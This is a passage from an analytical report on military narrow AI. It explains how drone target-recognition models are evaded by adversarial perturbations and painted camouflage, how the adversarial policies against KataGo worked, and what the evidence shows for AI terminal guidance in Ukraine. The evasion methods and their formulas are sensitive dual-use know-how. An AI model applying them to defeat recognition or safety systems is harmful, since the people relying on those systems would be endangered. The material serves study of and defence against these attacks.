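| Software supply | Flight controller, radio and pilot's station | Flight controller, navigation and recognition software, and planning computer | Grows |
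| Capture | Reveals the airframe, radio and flight controller | May also reveal the recognition model, maps and route | Grows |

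## How easily can battlefield image recognition be deceived?

An enemy can defeat a drone that recognises targets on its own by changing what its camera records, without hacking or jamming it. Researchers have fooled image recognition very effectively when they could alter the image directly, but with much less success when they had to print a pattern and photograph it outdoors. Photographs that appeared in May 2026 show Russian trucks painted in stripes, apparently to confuse Ukrainian drones, but nobody seems to have published evidence that the paint worked.

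### How an evasion attack works

A digital image is a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. A detector, the part of a recogniser that finds objects, combines these numbers through many layers of arithmetic to produce a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each object it may have found. Engineers choose a threshold, for example 0.25, and the software ignores anything that scores less. An attacker can therefore hide a truck by pushing its score below the threshold, without having to make it look like something else.

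Small changes can do this because an image has so many pixels. Take a very simple detector that multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. A truck covers 10,000 pixels, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each brightness by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which most people would hardly notice. By darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening the others, the attacker lowers the total by

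10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3

With the usual conversion from totals to confidence scores, a fall from 1.5 to −1.5 takes the confidence from 0.82 to 0.18. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, and would typically shift the total by only

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.03

Real detectors are far more complicated, but they are vulnerable for much the same reason. To find the right changes, an attacker with a copy of the model can run its training in reverse. Training keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error. The attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to increase the error. In general form, the attacker wants to

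maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is the image, δ the change, f the detector and y the correct answer. L measures the detector's error, and ε limits how much any pixel may change. A larger ε makes the attack stronger but easier for a person to see.

This version assumes that the attacker can set every pixel. Someone painting a truck controls only its surface, while the drone's position, the weather and the camera determine how that surface turns into pixels. The attacker therefore needs a pattern p that works on average:

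maximise the average over t of L(f(t(x, p)), y), subject to p being printable or paintable

Each t is one combination of angle, distance and lighting. A pattern that always hides the truck from one direction in ten, and never from the others, has an average success rate of 10 percent. A pattern that hides it 40 percent of the time from every direction has a higher average, although the truck's driver can't rely on it from any direction.

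The camera's resolution also limits the attacker. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals for vehicle roofs using only colours that their printer could reproduce. One decal was 2 m wide and had 256 pattern elements across. From the simulated drone's height, each camera pixel covered 5.6 cm of ground, so the decal was about 36 pixels wide. Each pixel's width spanned about seven elements, and the camera blended together any detail finer than a pixel.

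### Tests on recorded video

The Dutch research institute TNO tested an attack on military-vehicle recognition in 2024. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, describes the test, which used public video of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a self-propelled gun and a pickup truck. Each vehicle drove in circles at set distances of 1,000 to 5,000 m from the cameras, and the team used the recordings up to 4,500 m.

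The team trained YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018, to find the vehicles. The team then computed one faint pattern to lay over every frame, changing no pixel by more than 8/255 (about 3 percent) of the brightness range. They measured the effect on detection by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses vehicles, misplaces them or reports ones that aren't there.

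The team computed the pattern from vehicles 1,500 m away and tested it at seven other distances. In daytime infrared video, the average score fell from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength left it at 0.55, and a shuffled copy of the pattern lowered it only to 0.46, so most of the drop came from how the changes were arranged. In a preliminary trial, the pattern lowered the score from 0.59 to only 0.39 with a visibility limit of 4/255, but to 0.03 with a limit of 8/255.

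A pattern computed from two of the vehicles also worked on the other seven. It cut the score by 97 percent in daytime infrared. Patterns made the same way cut it by 87 percent in nighttime infrared and 75 percent in visible light. An attacker would therefore not need footage of every vehicle at every range.

But the attacker would need a copy of the model to compute the pattern, and access to the camera or its video stream to apply it. Van Lier and colleagues think the layered security of military systems makes such an attack unlikely, though the consequences could be severe. Because the pattern is faint, an operator watching the same video might not notice anything wrong. The team did not test newer detectors or ones that combine information from several frames.

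### Tests on real vehicles

An enemy does not need access to a drone to hide a vehicle from it with paint or film. For the preprint *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, which has not been peer reviewed, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a Peugeot 307 in patterned film, leaving parts such as the windows, wheels and headlights uncovered. They took 394 pictures of the car outdoors, before and after wrapping it, from the ground and from a rooftop.

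The researchers had designed the pattern to defeat YOLOv3. Its successor, YOLOv5, missed the plain car in 3.9 percent of the outdoor pictures and the wrapped car in 17 percent. In simulation, the pattern raised YOLOv5's miss rate from 29 to 60 percent. The pattern therefore hid about 43 percent of the cars YOLOv5 would otherwise have found in simulation, but only 14 percent of those it would have found outdoors.

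Newer detectors were harder to fool. YOLO11's miss rate rose only from about 4 to 7 percent, and two detectors of other types missed the wrapped car slightly less often than the plain one. The two sets of pictures were taken a week apart, so changes in light or weather may explain some of these smaller differences.

The pattern also lost some of its effect because the researchers had made it for a different car and had to stretch and crop it to fit the Peugeot before printing it. An army with thousands of identical trucks could avoid that loss, but it would have less control over the light. In pictures taken towards dusk, YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car only 7.6 percent of the time, probably because the camera recorded less of the pattern's detail.

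Di and colleagues also took 26 pictures of the car from a drone. Various detectors labelled it a snowboard, a mobile phone or a bottle. The pictures show mostly the patterned roof and little of the wheels and windows that help to identify a car from the ground. This suggests that drones are easier to deceive than ground cameras, but the researchers give no miss rate for these pictures.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tried to hide a car from a version of the YOLOv3 object detector trained on overhead images. In simulation, printed strips around the car worked best, reducing the detector's confidence by up to 86 percent on average. On a real car, a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 m on the roof worked better because it stayed in view more consistently. It reduced confidence by roughly 66 to 80 percent.

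Shrestha and colleagues, by contrast, detected no effect from their printed decals. However, their test could not rule out a success rate as high as 13.3 percent, and their simulation had predicted 12.1 percent. In the simulation, they also compared each decal with a control of the same size. Much of the apparent success against detectors came from putting any object on the vehicle. No detector did more than 2.6 percentage points worse with the attack decal than with the control. Tests without a control may therefore attribute to the pattern an effect that a plain sheet would also have.

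Earlier researchers also disagreed, according to Shrestha and colleagues' review. Du and colleagues found that printed patches on and around cars worked against an overhead detector. Hartnett and colleagues concluded that the attack was substantially harder from above than in earlier tests, and that the real threat might be lower than those tests suggested.

Ideally, a military pattern should also hide the vehicle from people. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) points out that many existing designs are conspicuous or use colours that are hard to produce with real pigments and textiles. It proposes patterns that use a restricted palette and look more like ordinary camouflage. Each of these restrictions leaves the attacker fewer patterns to choose from.

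### Russia's striped trucks

Russian crews took a simpler approach in 2026 and made no attempt to deceive human observers. Photographs posted on social media in late May showed heavy Ural and KAMAZ trucks with white zebra-like stripes or leaf-like swirls over their usual dark green. The paint covered most outer surfaces, including the wheels and tyres (Newdick, 2026, *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*). The term "dazzle" comes from the patterns on British warships in the First World War, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

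The likely reason was Ukraine's campaign against Russian supply routes 30 to 180 km behind the front. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* reports that strikes at these ranges quadrupled between February and May. One of the main weapons was the Hornet, which costs about $4,600. Its developers trained its targeting software on thousands of hours of footage of Russian vehicles.

Such training may have made the software too dependent on the trucks' usual appearance. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy explains that Russian vehicles share colours and markings, which a model learns to associate with trucks (reported in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*). Todd Humphreys, whose team spoofed the drone at White Sands, says the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the training images.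 An enemy can cause this kind of distribution shift on purpose without a copy of the model, by guessing what the training data left out.

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. In UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), he says engineers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles. Russian crews could then change the paint, and engineers would have to retrain it again. Other experts Chapple interviewed for *Zebra Trucks* also expected vivid patterns to work only for a short time. Painted trucks might even become easier to find than plain ones. Newdick notes that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so engineers could train a drone to hunt for the stripes.

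Newdick wrote on 1 June that it remained to be seen whether the stripes worked, and neither army appears to have published a measurement since. A spokesperson for Brave1 said Russia was adapting but Ukraine was adapting faster, according to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a translation of an article in The Economist. Brave1 promotes Ukrainian military technology, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, but that count excludes trucks that drones flew past. Measuring the stripes' effect would require knowing how many painted and plain trucks came into view and what share of each the software found. Ukraine may have those figures, but publishing them would help Russia choose which paint to use.

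Brave1 says a person authorises every strike, and the Ukrainian publication Defence Express doubts that painted stripes would matter to an operator, who might not even see them through a thermal camera. But if the paint stops the software from flagging a truck when it scans the road, the operator may never look at it.

Against a pilot searching with an ordinary camera, the stripes probably make matters worse. Imagine that they lower the chance of detection by 30 percentage points when software does the searching and raise it by 10 points when a person does. If software does the searching in a share q of encounters, the paint helps only when

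0.3q > 0.1(1 − q)

which means q must be above 25 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same stripes could protect a truck far behind the front and endanger it near ordinary FPV pilots. Most combat drones still have a human pilot, so few Russian crews near the front have much reason to paint their trucks this way.

### Defences and the enemy's possible replies

Engineers can prepare a detector for attacks by including them in its training. In adversarial training, they repeatedly attack the model, add the altered pictures with correct labels and adjust the weights. They are trying to

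minimise over the weights w: the average of [the largest L(f_w(x + δ), y) that any permitted δ can cause]

If finding each attack takes ten steps, adversarial training takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training, and it often makes the detector somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures. Engineers also have to decide in advance which kinds of changes to train against, so a detector trained against faint noise may still fail when somebody paints the truck. The mathematical guarantees known as certified robustness have the same limitation, since they usually cover only small changes.

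A drone could instead carry several types of sensor, since a pattern made for one may work less well against another. In TNO's tests, a pattern made for daytime infrared cut the detector's score by only 29 percent in visible light, and one made for visible light cut it by only 7 percent in daytime infrared. Similarly, painted stripes that show up clearly on an ordinary camera may not appear in infrared, especially at longer wavelengths.

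An enemy can respond by attacking both sensors. Armies already use multispectral camouflage, which is meant to work at several wavelengths, and Zhu and colleagues (2021) used small bulbs to fool a thermal detector that looks for pedestrians. A second camera also adds weight and cost, and engineers have to decide what the drone should do when its sensors disagree. If an enemy can fool each sensor half the time, independently, the two possible rules have opposite strengths:

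| Rule for attacking | Chance that the enemy hides a real truck | Chance that a decoy draws an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports a truck | 25 percent | 75 percent |
| Both sensors report a truck | 75 percent | 25 percent |

An army that is short of drones or fighting near civilians would want both sensors to agree, while one flying plenty of cheap drones over an empty supply road might accept a detection from either one.

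Software can also compare successive frames of video. If a pattern hid a truck in 90 percent of frames and each frame were an independent trial, the chance of hiding it in all 30 frames of one second would be

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4 percent

A pattern on a truck that deceives a drone's software in one video frame will often work in the following ones too, because the truck looks almost the same in each. As the drone approaches, the changing angle and distance give the software a better chance of recognising the truck, so the attacker optimises the pattern for many viewpoints. Woo and Lee note that researchers have also designed patches that disrupt both detection and tracking between frames. Checking for consistency across frames does not help against a good plywood howitzer, because it looks like a howitzer in every frame.

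Retraining can deal with a particular pattern once engineers have pictures of it, but these may be scarce. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) studies the use of generative AI to edit images for retraining. Its test on real camouflaged vehicles used pictures from the web, 93 with foliage and 141 with netting. The vehicles were mostly easy to see, but similar types were hard to tell apart. Camouflage may therefore cause a drone to detect a howitzer but mistake it for a tank.

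Engineers could also edit thousands of different paint schemes onto existing pictures before an enemy uses any of them. Training on these pictures might make the model rely on a truck's shape more than its colour. Di and colleagues suggest that large, varied training sets already do this to some extent, which may be one reason their pattern worked so poorly outdoors. To fool such a model, an enemy would have to disguise the shape as well, for instance with netting or a false superstructure, which is slower and more expensive than painting.

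### What happened when engineers defended KataGo

KataGo is a freely available program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games when KataGo played at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

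The attacking program exploited a blind spot by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and, without a computer's help, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program. Normal opponents rarely play this way, so KataGo's many games against them had not exposed the weakness.

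The weakness proved difficult to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training, the equivalent of retraining a detector on striped trucks. In the second, the researchers trained attacker and defender against each other over many rounds. In the third, they used a new version of the program with a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat the three defended programs in 91, 81 and 78 percent of games respectively, mostly with variations on the same ring.

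Go favours attackers because a researcher can play millions of games against an exact copy of KataGo, and every move reaches the program as intended. A Russian truck crew cannot test a paint scheme millions of times without a copy of the drone's recognition model, and even then dust, shadows and distance will alter the pattern. We can therefore infer little from the attacks on KataGo about how often paint would hide a truck, but they do show that a repair may stop one version of an attack without removing the underlying flaw. Engineers who retrain a detector on stripes should test it on swirls, netting and mud before assuming they have solved the problem.

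### Evidence from the laboratory, the field and combat

In the laboratory, an attacker who has a detector's model and can alter its input can make the detector nearly useless. TNO showed this for military vehicles in both visible light and infrared. The result is mainly a warning about hacking and captured drones, since an enemy needs one or the other to repeat it.

Field tests are less alarming. Computed patterns had some effect on real cars, but it varied with the detector, the light and the angle, and one careful test found no effect. These tests used civilian cars and general-purpose or civilian detectors. A military detector might be easier to deceive if it was trained on far fewer pictures, or harder if it was trained on combat footage. Trials on actual weapons would help settle this, and DARPA's SABER programme is meant to provide some.

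The public evidence from combat concerns only crude methods. Besides the striped trucks and the decoys that both armies use, Russia has covered the wings of parked bombers with old tyres since 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. She was describing how models behave and did not report that a Ukrainian drone or missile had missed. There seems to be no public record of anyone using a computed pattern in battle, though a successful user would want to keep it secret.

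Crude methods still deserve attention because they cost so little. If $50 of paint goes on a $50,000 truck, it pays for itself by preventing one loss in every thousand trucks painted. An enemy can therefore afford to try many untested patterns, and the defender has to find out which ones work.

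## When does narrow AI outperform crewed and remotely piloted systems?

Narrow AI has the clearest advantage when a person cannot finish the job because the radio link fails or the attack is over in seconds. It can also be the better choice when pilots are scarce, the work would put a crew in extreme danger, or the task is limited and engineers have plenty of data for it. An autonomous drone that can sometimes be fooled by paint on a target may still be a better weapon than a piloted drone that usually crashes before reaching the target.

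### When the link fails

*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) quotes a Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, who hit what appeared to be a Russian tank from 20 km away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. His drone had terminal guidance, so it no longer needed a link to the pilot once it had locked on.

Even without jamming, hills and buildings block the pilot's radio signal as the drone descends, and CSIS reports that the signal can arrive two to three seconds late. A truck moving at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 m in that time, so the pilot steers toward a place the truck has already left. Software on the drone avoids most of this delay. In The Fourth Law's module, one algorithm follows the target and another controls the flight, while a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline as the drone gets closer.

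The software usually flies only the final 100 to 1,000 m, as Bondar explains in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. Most of the evidence from Ukraine therefore compares two ways of finishing an attack that a person began.

### How good the combat numbers are

The most quoted hit rates come from Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1. In Reuters' *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (2024), he said that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time and new pilots as little as 10 percent. He predicted that AI-operated drones could reach about 80 percent. The figures for pilots are an official's estimates and are not backed by published flight records.

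CSIS's figures from the following year, 10 to 20 percent without automatic navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it, are also claims. They come from interviews. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those people sell the technology. CSIS describes the gain as three- to fourfold, which fits only a starting point of 20 percent. The midpoints of its ranges, 15 and 75 percent, give a fivefold gain.

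The pilots were probably not comparable either. CSIS puts the success rate of most cheap FPV missions at 10 to 15 percent, but says highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50 percent. Software that hits 75 percent of the time succeeds less than twice as often as a skilled pilot who hits 40 percent of the time. The study also does not match the two groups by target, weather or jamming. Guidance modules were scarce in 2024, so units may have saved them for suitable targets, which would raise the success rate, or for targets that nobody could hit by hand, which would lower it.

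Building on the CSIS estimate, Breaking Defense suggested that putting AI on half of Ukraine's drones would bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". The hit rates alone do not support that figure. If half the drones become four times as effective and the others stay the same, the fleet becomes 2.5 times as effective. The rest of the claimed increase would have to come from buying far more drones.

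The best measured success rate for piloted drones is still the 43 percent that Jajcay recorded for his own team. It falls to between 20 and 30 percent if the missions the team had to decline are included. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that prevented takeoff, which guidance software would not fix. Most of the flights were also against targets that another weapon had already hit, so they are weak evidence of how well pilots do against a moving vehicle.

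Jajcay also compared his drones with mortars. A drone flight cost about $500 and took 15 minutes from request to strike, whereas a mortar shell cost less than $100 and a good crew could fire within five minutes. An AI-guided drone may therefore outperform a piloted one and still be the wrong weapon. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* (2025) warns Western armed forces against copying Ukraine's reliance on drones.

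Brave1's trial of terminal guidance in September 2026 at least gave every company the same task. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that each team had up to three attempts and had to hit the moving target twice to pass. If p is the true chance of a hit, the chance of passing is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

A system that hits 60 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of passing, and one that hits 80 percent of the time has a 90 percent chance. If all seven systems had a true hit rate of 80 percent, six or more would pass in about 84 percent of such trials. If the rate were 60 percent, six or more would still pass in 23 percent of trials. The result therefore favours the 80 percent rate but does not establish it. The published conditions included no jamming or decoys.

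Other figures from 2026 measure how much Ukraine uses AI guidance. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that hits with AI guidance rose tenfold from the start of the year. Units could have achieved that increase by flying ten times as many of the drones, with no improvement in the hit rate.

The same problem applies to the Hornet. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) attributes the figure to one defence source, who confirmed it to the defence publisher Janes on 2 September. The figure covers three months, and the source said most of the strikes used AI guidance. At about $4,600 each, 10,000 Hornets cost $46 million. If half of them hit, each hit cost $9,200. If a tenth did, each hit cost $46,000, about what a truck might be worth.

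Use on this scale is still some evidence that the guidance helps, because Ukrainian commanders could spend the money on other drones. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) thinks Jajcay was right to be disappointed at the time, but that AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. The guidance spread to FPV drones from 2025 and to mid-range drones in 2026. Jajcay's figures are thus a fair baseline for ordinary radio drones in 2024 and early 2025, but they are of little use for judging what the newest drones can do.

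### A break-even example

How much deception an army can tolerate depends mostly on how often its pilots lose their links. The percentages in this example are invented to illustrate the point. On a heavily jammed front, a piloted drone keeps its link until impact on 40 percent of flights, and the pilot then hits the target 80 percent of the time:

0.40 × 0.80 = 32 percent

An AI-guided drone needs the link only until the pilot locks on, and it gets that far on 85 percent of flights. The software also hits 80 percent of the time, provided that nothing deceives it:

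0.85 × 0.80 = 68 percent

Suppose the enemy deceives a share d of the AI-guided attacks and that all of these miss. The AI stays ahead while

0.68 × (1 − d) > 0.32, which means d must be below about 53 percent

The patterned film on the Peugeot, by comparison, hid only 14 percent of the cars that YOLOv5 would otherwise have found outdoors. If the AI were deceived at that rate, its success rate would fall from 68 to 58 percent, which is still far higher than the pilot's.

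Where there is little jamming, the piloted drone might keep its link on 95 percent of flights and the AI-guided one might reach its lock-on point on 97 percent. Their success rates are then 76 and 77.6 percent, and the AI loses its lead if the enemy deceives it in about 2 percent of attacks. The lead is this small because the pilot rarely loses the link, not because the software performs worse.

The example so far assumes that nobody deceives the pilot. If decoys also ruin 20 percent of the pilot's attacks, the break-even point rises from 53 to 62 percent on the jammed front and from 2 to 22 percent on the quiet one. An army that faces little jamming therefore needs to know how well its pilots recognise decoys before it can choose.

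Price changes the result as well. Say a piloted drone costs $500 and guidance adds $100. On the jammed front, each hit costs

piloted: $500 / 0.32 ≈ $1,560

AI-guided: $600 / 0.68 ≈ $880

The AI remains cheaper per hit until the enemy deceives about 44 percent of attacks. On the quiet front, a hit costs about $660 with a pilot and $770 with AI, so the module isn't worth buying there even if the enemy never deceives it. It would have to cost less than about $11 to pay for itself. A fibre-optic drone avoids the jamming without AI, but if its cable adds $1,000 and it hits 76 percent of the time, each hit costs almost $2,000.

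A miss in an empty field costs the price of the drone, while a hit on a friendly truck or a bus can cost far more. Let V be the value of hitting the right target and H the harm of hitting a wrong one. Assume that the AI hits something it should not on 2 percent of flights and the pilot on 0.5 percent. Ignoring the price of the drones and any deception, the AI is preferable on the jammed front while

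(0.68 − 0.32) × V > (0.02 − 0.005) × H, which means H must be less than 24 times V

On the quiet front, the extra hits amount to only 1.6 percent of flights, so for narrow AI to be the better choice, the harm of hitting the wrong vehicle (H) would have to be less than about 1.1 times the value of hitting the right one (V). That may be true on a road where only military trucks drive, but not in a town.

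The risk also grows with the distance a drone flies alone. An expert interviewed by UNN gives the example of a drone sent 200 km on its own. An error on the way could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians, and nobody would be in contact to stop it.

### When there is no time to react

Warships have relied on automatic guns for decades because the last part of a missile attack happens too fast for a gunner to respond. The best-known is the American Phalanx, in service since 1980, which combines radars with a 20 mm cannon that fires up to 75 rounds a second. In automatic mode, it searches for incoming objects, calculates whether they threaten the ship based on their speed and course, and fires at those that do. It also tracks its own rounds to correct its aim.

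The curve of the Earth limits the warning a ship gets. A radar h₁ metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at a height of h₂ metres from a distance, in kilometres, of roughly

4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

A radar 15 m above the water can detect a missile flying at 3 m from about 23 km away. At 300 m/s, the missile covers that distance in 77 seconds. But the Phalanx gun is effective only over about the last 1.5 km, which the missile crosses in five seconds. A crew may have time to decide whether to switch the gun to automatic, but nobody could aim it by hand in those five seconds.

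Two incidents in the Persian Gulf show the risks of using the Phalanx gun's automatic mode and of not using it. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark*, whose Phalanx was not in automatic mode. The gun did not fire, though it might not have stopped the missiles anyway. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. In February 1991 the frigate USS *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in automatic mode during an Iraqi missile attack. The nearby battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, metallic strips meant to confuse the missile's radar. The *Jarrett*'s gun fired at the chaff and several rounds struck the *Missouri*, though nobody died.

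The weapon has also hit the wrong target in peacetime. During an exercise in 1996, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 aircraft towing its practice target, though both crew members ejected safely. In January 2024, however, the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx to destroy a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile of the ship. One success does not establish a hit rate, but in this case no slower defence remained.

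The Phalanx follows rules that engineers wrote and does not learn to recognise objects from pictures, so it counts as narrow AI only in the broad sense of software built for one limited task. The sea also makes that task easier, since very few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at 300 m/s. A gun that protects soldiers from small drones has to distinguish slow targets from birds and friendly drones. Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms* describes Edda, a land-based turret for this purpose. Such weapons need separate tests, because automation's good record against fast missiles may not carry over to them.

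### Scarce pilots, dangerous work and plentiful data

FPV drones need many highly skilled people (Small Wars Journal, 2026). According to Jajcay, Ukraine's basic course lasts about five weeks, and training a very good pilot takes months. Most of the pilots he met had learned on the job, and even the experienced ones regularly flew into trees and power lines.

New pilots gain the most from guidance software. If the software lets any pilot hit 70 percent of the time, a novice who hits 10 percent without it becomes seven times as effective, while an expert who hits 50 percent becomes only 1.4 times as effective. The novice's actual gain is somewhat smaller, because a person still has to fly the drone to the right area and find the target. An army with few guidance modules should therefore give them to its newest pilots, unless it needs them for targets that even experts miss.

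Extreme danger is a good reason to remove a vehicle's crew, but remote control can do that without AI. In April 2026 President Zelenskyy announced that Ukrainian ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry or Ukrainian casualties (The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026)). Ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year. The Decoder cites a remotely controlled attack near Lyptsi as an example of an uncrewed operation that was not autonomous.

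AI makes remote operators safer when the enemy can reach them, because they can leave once the drone can fly without them. Ukrainian FPV drone crews usually work about 10 to 15 km behind the front line, well within range of Russian drones.

Narrow AI can be very useful when the task is limited and examples are plentiful, as with Ukraine's Zvook microphone network. The Decoder reports that a station costs about $500, hears drones up to 4.8 km away and delivers a result within 12 seconds. At that range, each station covers about 72 square km, so the network's 20,000 square km would need at least 276 stations, even without overlap. Staffing each station with one human listener in three daily shifts would take more than 800 people. A false alarm also does little harm as long as somebody checks before anyone shoots.

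Recognising vehicles varies more between settings than recognising engine noise does. Breaking Defense reports that Ukrainian developers often train guidance models for a particular sector of the front and a particular type of drone. A reconnaissance drone films a truck from high above, while an FPV drone films it from low down. Ukraine may therefore have millions of pictures but too few that suit a new camera or a new part of the front.

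### Air combat

Software has most directly beaten an expert human in air combat. In August 2020 DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other. The winning program, by Heron Systems, then won all five simulated fights against an experienced F-16 pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset.

Heron had trained its program by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by playing huge numbers of simulated fights and receiving rewards for good results. The program aimed very precisely and often attacked head-on. Pilots avoid such attacks in training because they risk a collision, but a simulated aircraft has no crew to lose.

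But the simulator gave the software a large advantage by supplying the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, which the human had to judge by looking. The aircraft also had only guns, so neither side had to deal with missiles, jamming or a target beyond visual range. The result shows that software can outmanoeuvre an expert in a close fight when it has perfect information, which an enemy in a real fight would try to deny it.

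DARPA and the US Air Force next put AI in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate how other aircraft handle and carries safety pilots who can take over. It first flew under AI control in December 2022. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, passing within about 600 m at a combined speed of about 1,900 km/h. The engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 flights, and DARPA said the safety pilots never had to take control during the dogfights.

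The software flew a real fighter close to another one without breaking the safety rules, but DARPA did not disclose who won, so the flights do not establish whether it outperformed the pilot. The X-62A reportedly had no radar at the time and received its opponent's position over a data link. An enemy aircraft would not share its position, and a jammer could cut the link between friendly aircraft.

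Researchers have since worked on this weakness. DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, deals with fights beyond visual range, where aircraft have only partial and uncertain sensor data. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing had an AI agent, Centaur, fly a Gripen E fighter in beyond-visual-range combat exercises, once against a real aircraft. Centaur manoeuvred the fighter and cued the pilot to fire. The companies presented the flights as a success but published no series of results against human opponents. The work is divided much as it is on an FPV drone with target lock, except that the person stays on board and decides whether to shoot.

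### Where the software has fallen short

Not all the Ukrainian units that tried AI guidance early liked it. In a *Forbes* report summarised by Euromaidan Press, developers claim hit rates of 80 percent, but the commander of the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit reported mixed results from its own tests. According to the summary, human pilots remained superior. It also estimates that jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach their targets. Pilots may therefore fly better than the software, but only while the link to the drone holds.

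Russia also had trouble. It introduced automatic guidance on the Lancet, a widely used strike drone, and then apparently abandoned it, according to Breaking Defense. The reason is unclear. Industry figures told Pavlov and Hunder in late 2025 that guidance software often still needed improvement and performed differently depending on battlefield conditions.

Following a target is also easier than finding one. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concludes that drones with machine vision can continue towards a target after losing contact with their operator, but cannot tell targets apart without human help. Janes now describes the Hornet as able to detect, track and attack targets by itself, so ISW's conclusion may be out of date for that drone. However, the Janes description does not show how often the Hornet picks the right vehicle.

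The most recent warning comes from a test of the Bumblebee, the quadcopter that struck the warehouse at Borysivka. Its manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, is turning it into an interceptor that finds small enemy drones and rams them in the air. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force held the test at Fort Benning, Georgia, on 8 July 2026. Operators and Army officials saw progress but said the software needed more work before production, according to Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* (2026).

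A rough calculation suggests why ramming a drone is harder than hitting a building or a truck. At a distance of 100 m, a camera with a 90-degree field of view and a picture 1,280 pixels wide covers a width of 200 m, so a truck 6 m long fills about 38 pixels and a drone 30 cm wide only about two. If the interceptor and its target are flying toward each other at 100 km/h each, the interceptor has 1.8 seconds left. It also has to match the other drone's height, while a drone attacking a truck can mostly infer its target's height from the ground.

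Larger targets are easier to track automatically. A Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, has a wingspan of about 2.5 m and would fill 16 pixels in the same picture. Martyshchenko reports that Ukraine increasingly relies on automatic guidance to intercept these drones. An operator locks on to the Shahed, and the interceptor then flies to it even in bad weather or under jamming.

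### Choosing by task

Ukraine's practice suggests that the choice between autonomy and human control depends partly on the target's value. A Russian security source cited by Janes said that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia fly along programmed routes, but that operators still control some of those sent against high-value targets. CSIS found that the Lyutyi, a long-range drone reportedly behind up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flew part of its route autonomously but made its final approach mainly under manual control. Keeping a link to an operator may be worthwhile when each drone is expensive and has to strike one particular part of a refinery.

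The choices in the table follow from the evidence and the break-even example. They apply to current technology, and several would change with better tests or a different enemy.

| Task | Preferred choice | Reason | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a missile in its last seconds before reaching a ship | Narrow AI, after a person has switched it on | A gunner has about five seconds | Friendly aircraft or chaff in the area |
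| Listening for drones over a large area | Narrow AI | Limited task, many examples, cheap false alarms | A new engine sound, until engineers retrain the model |
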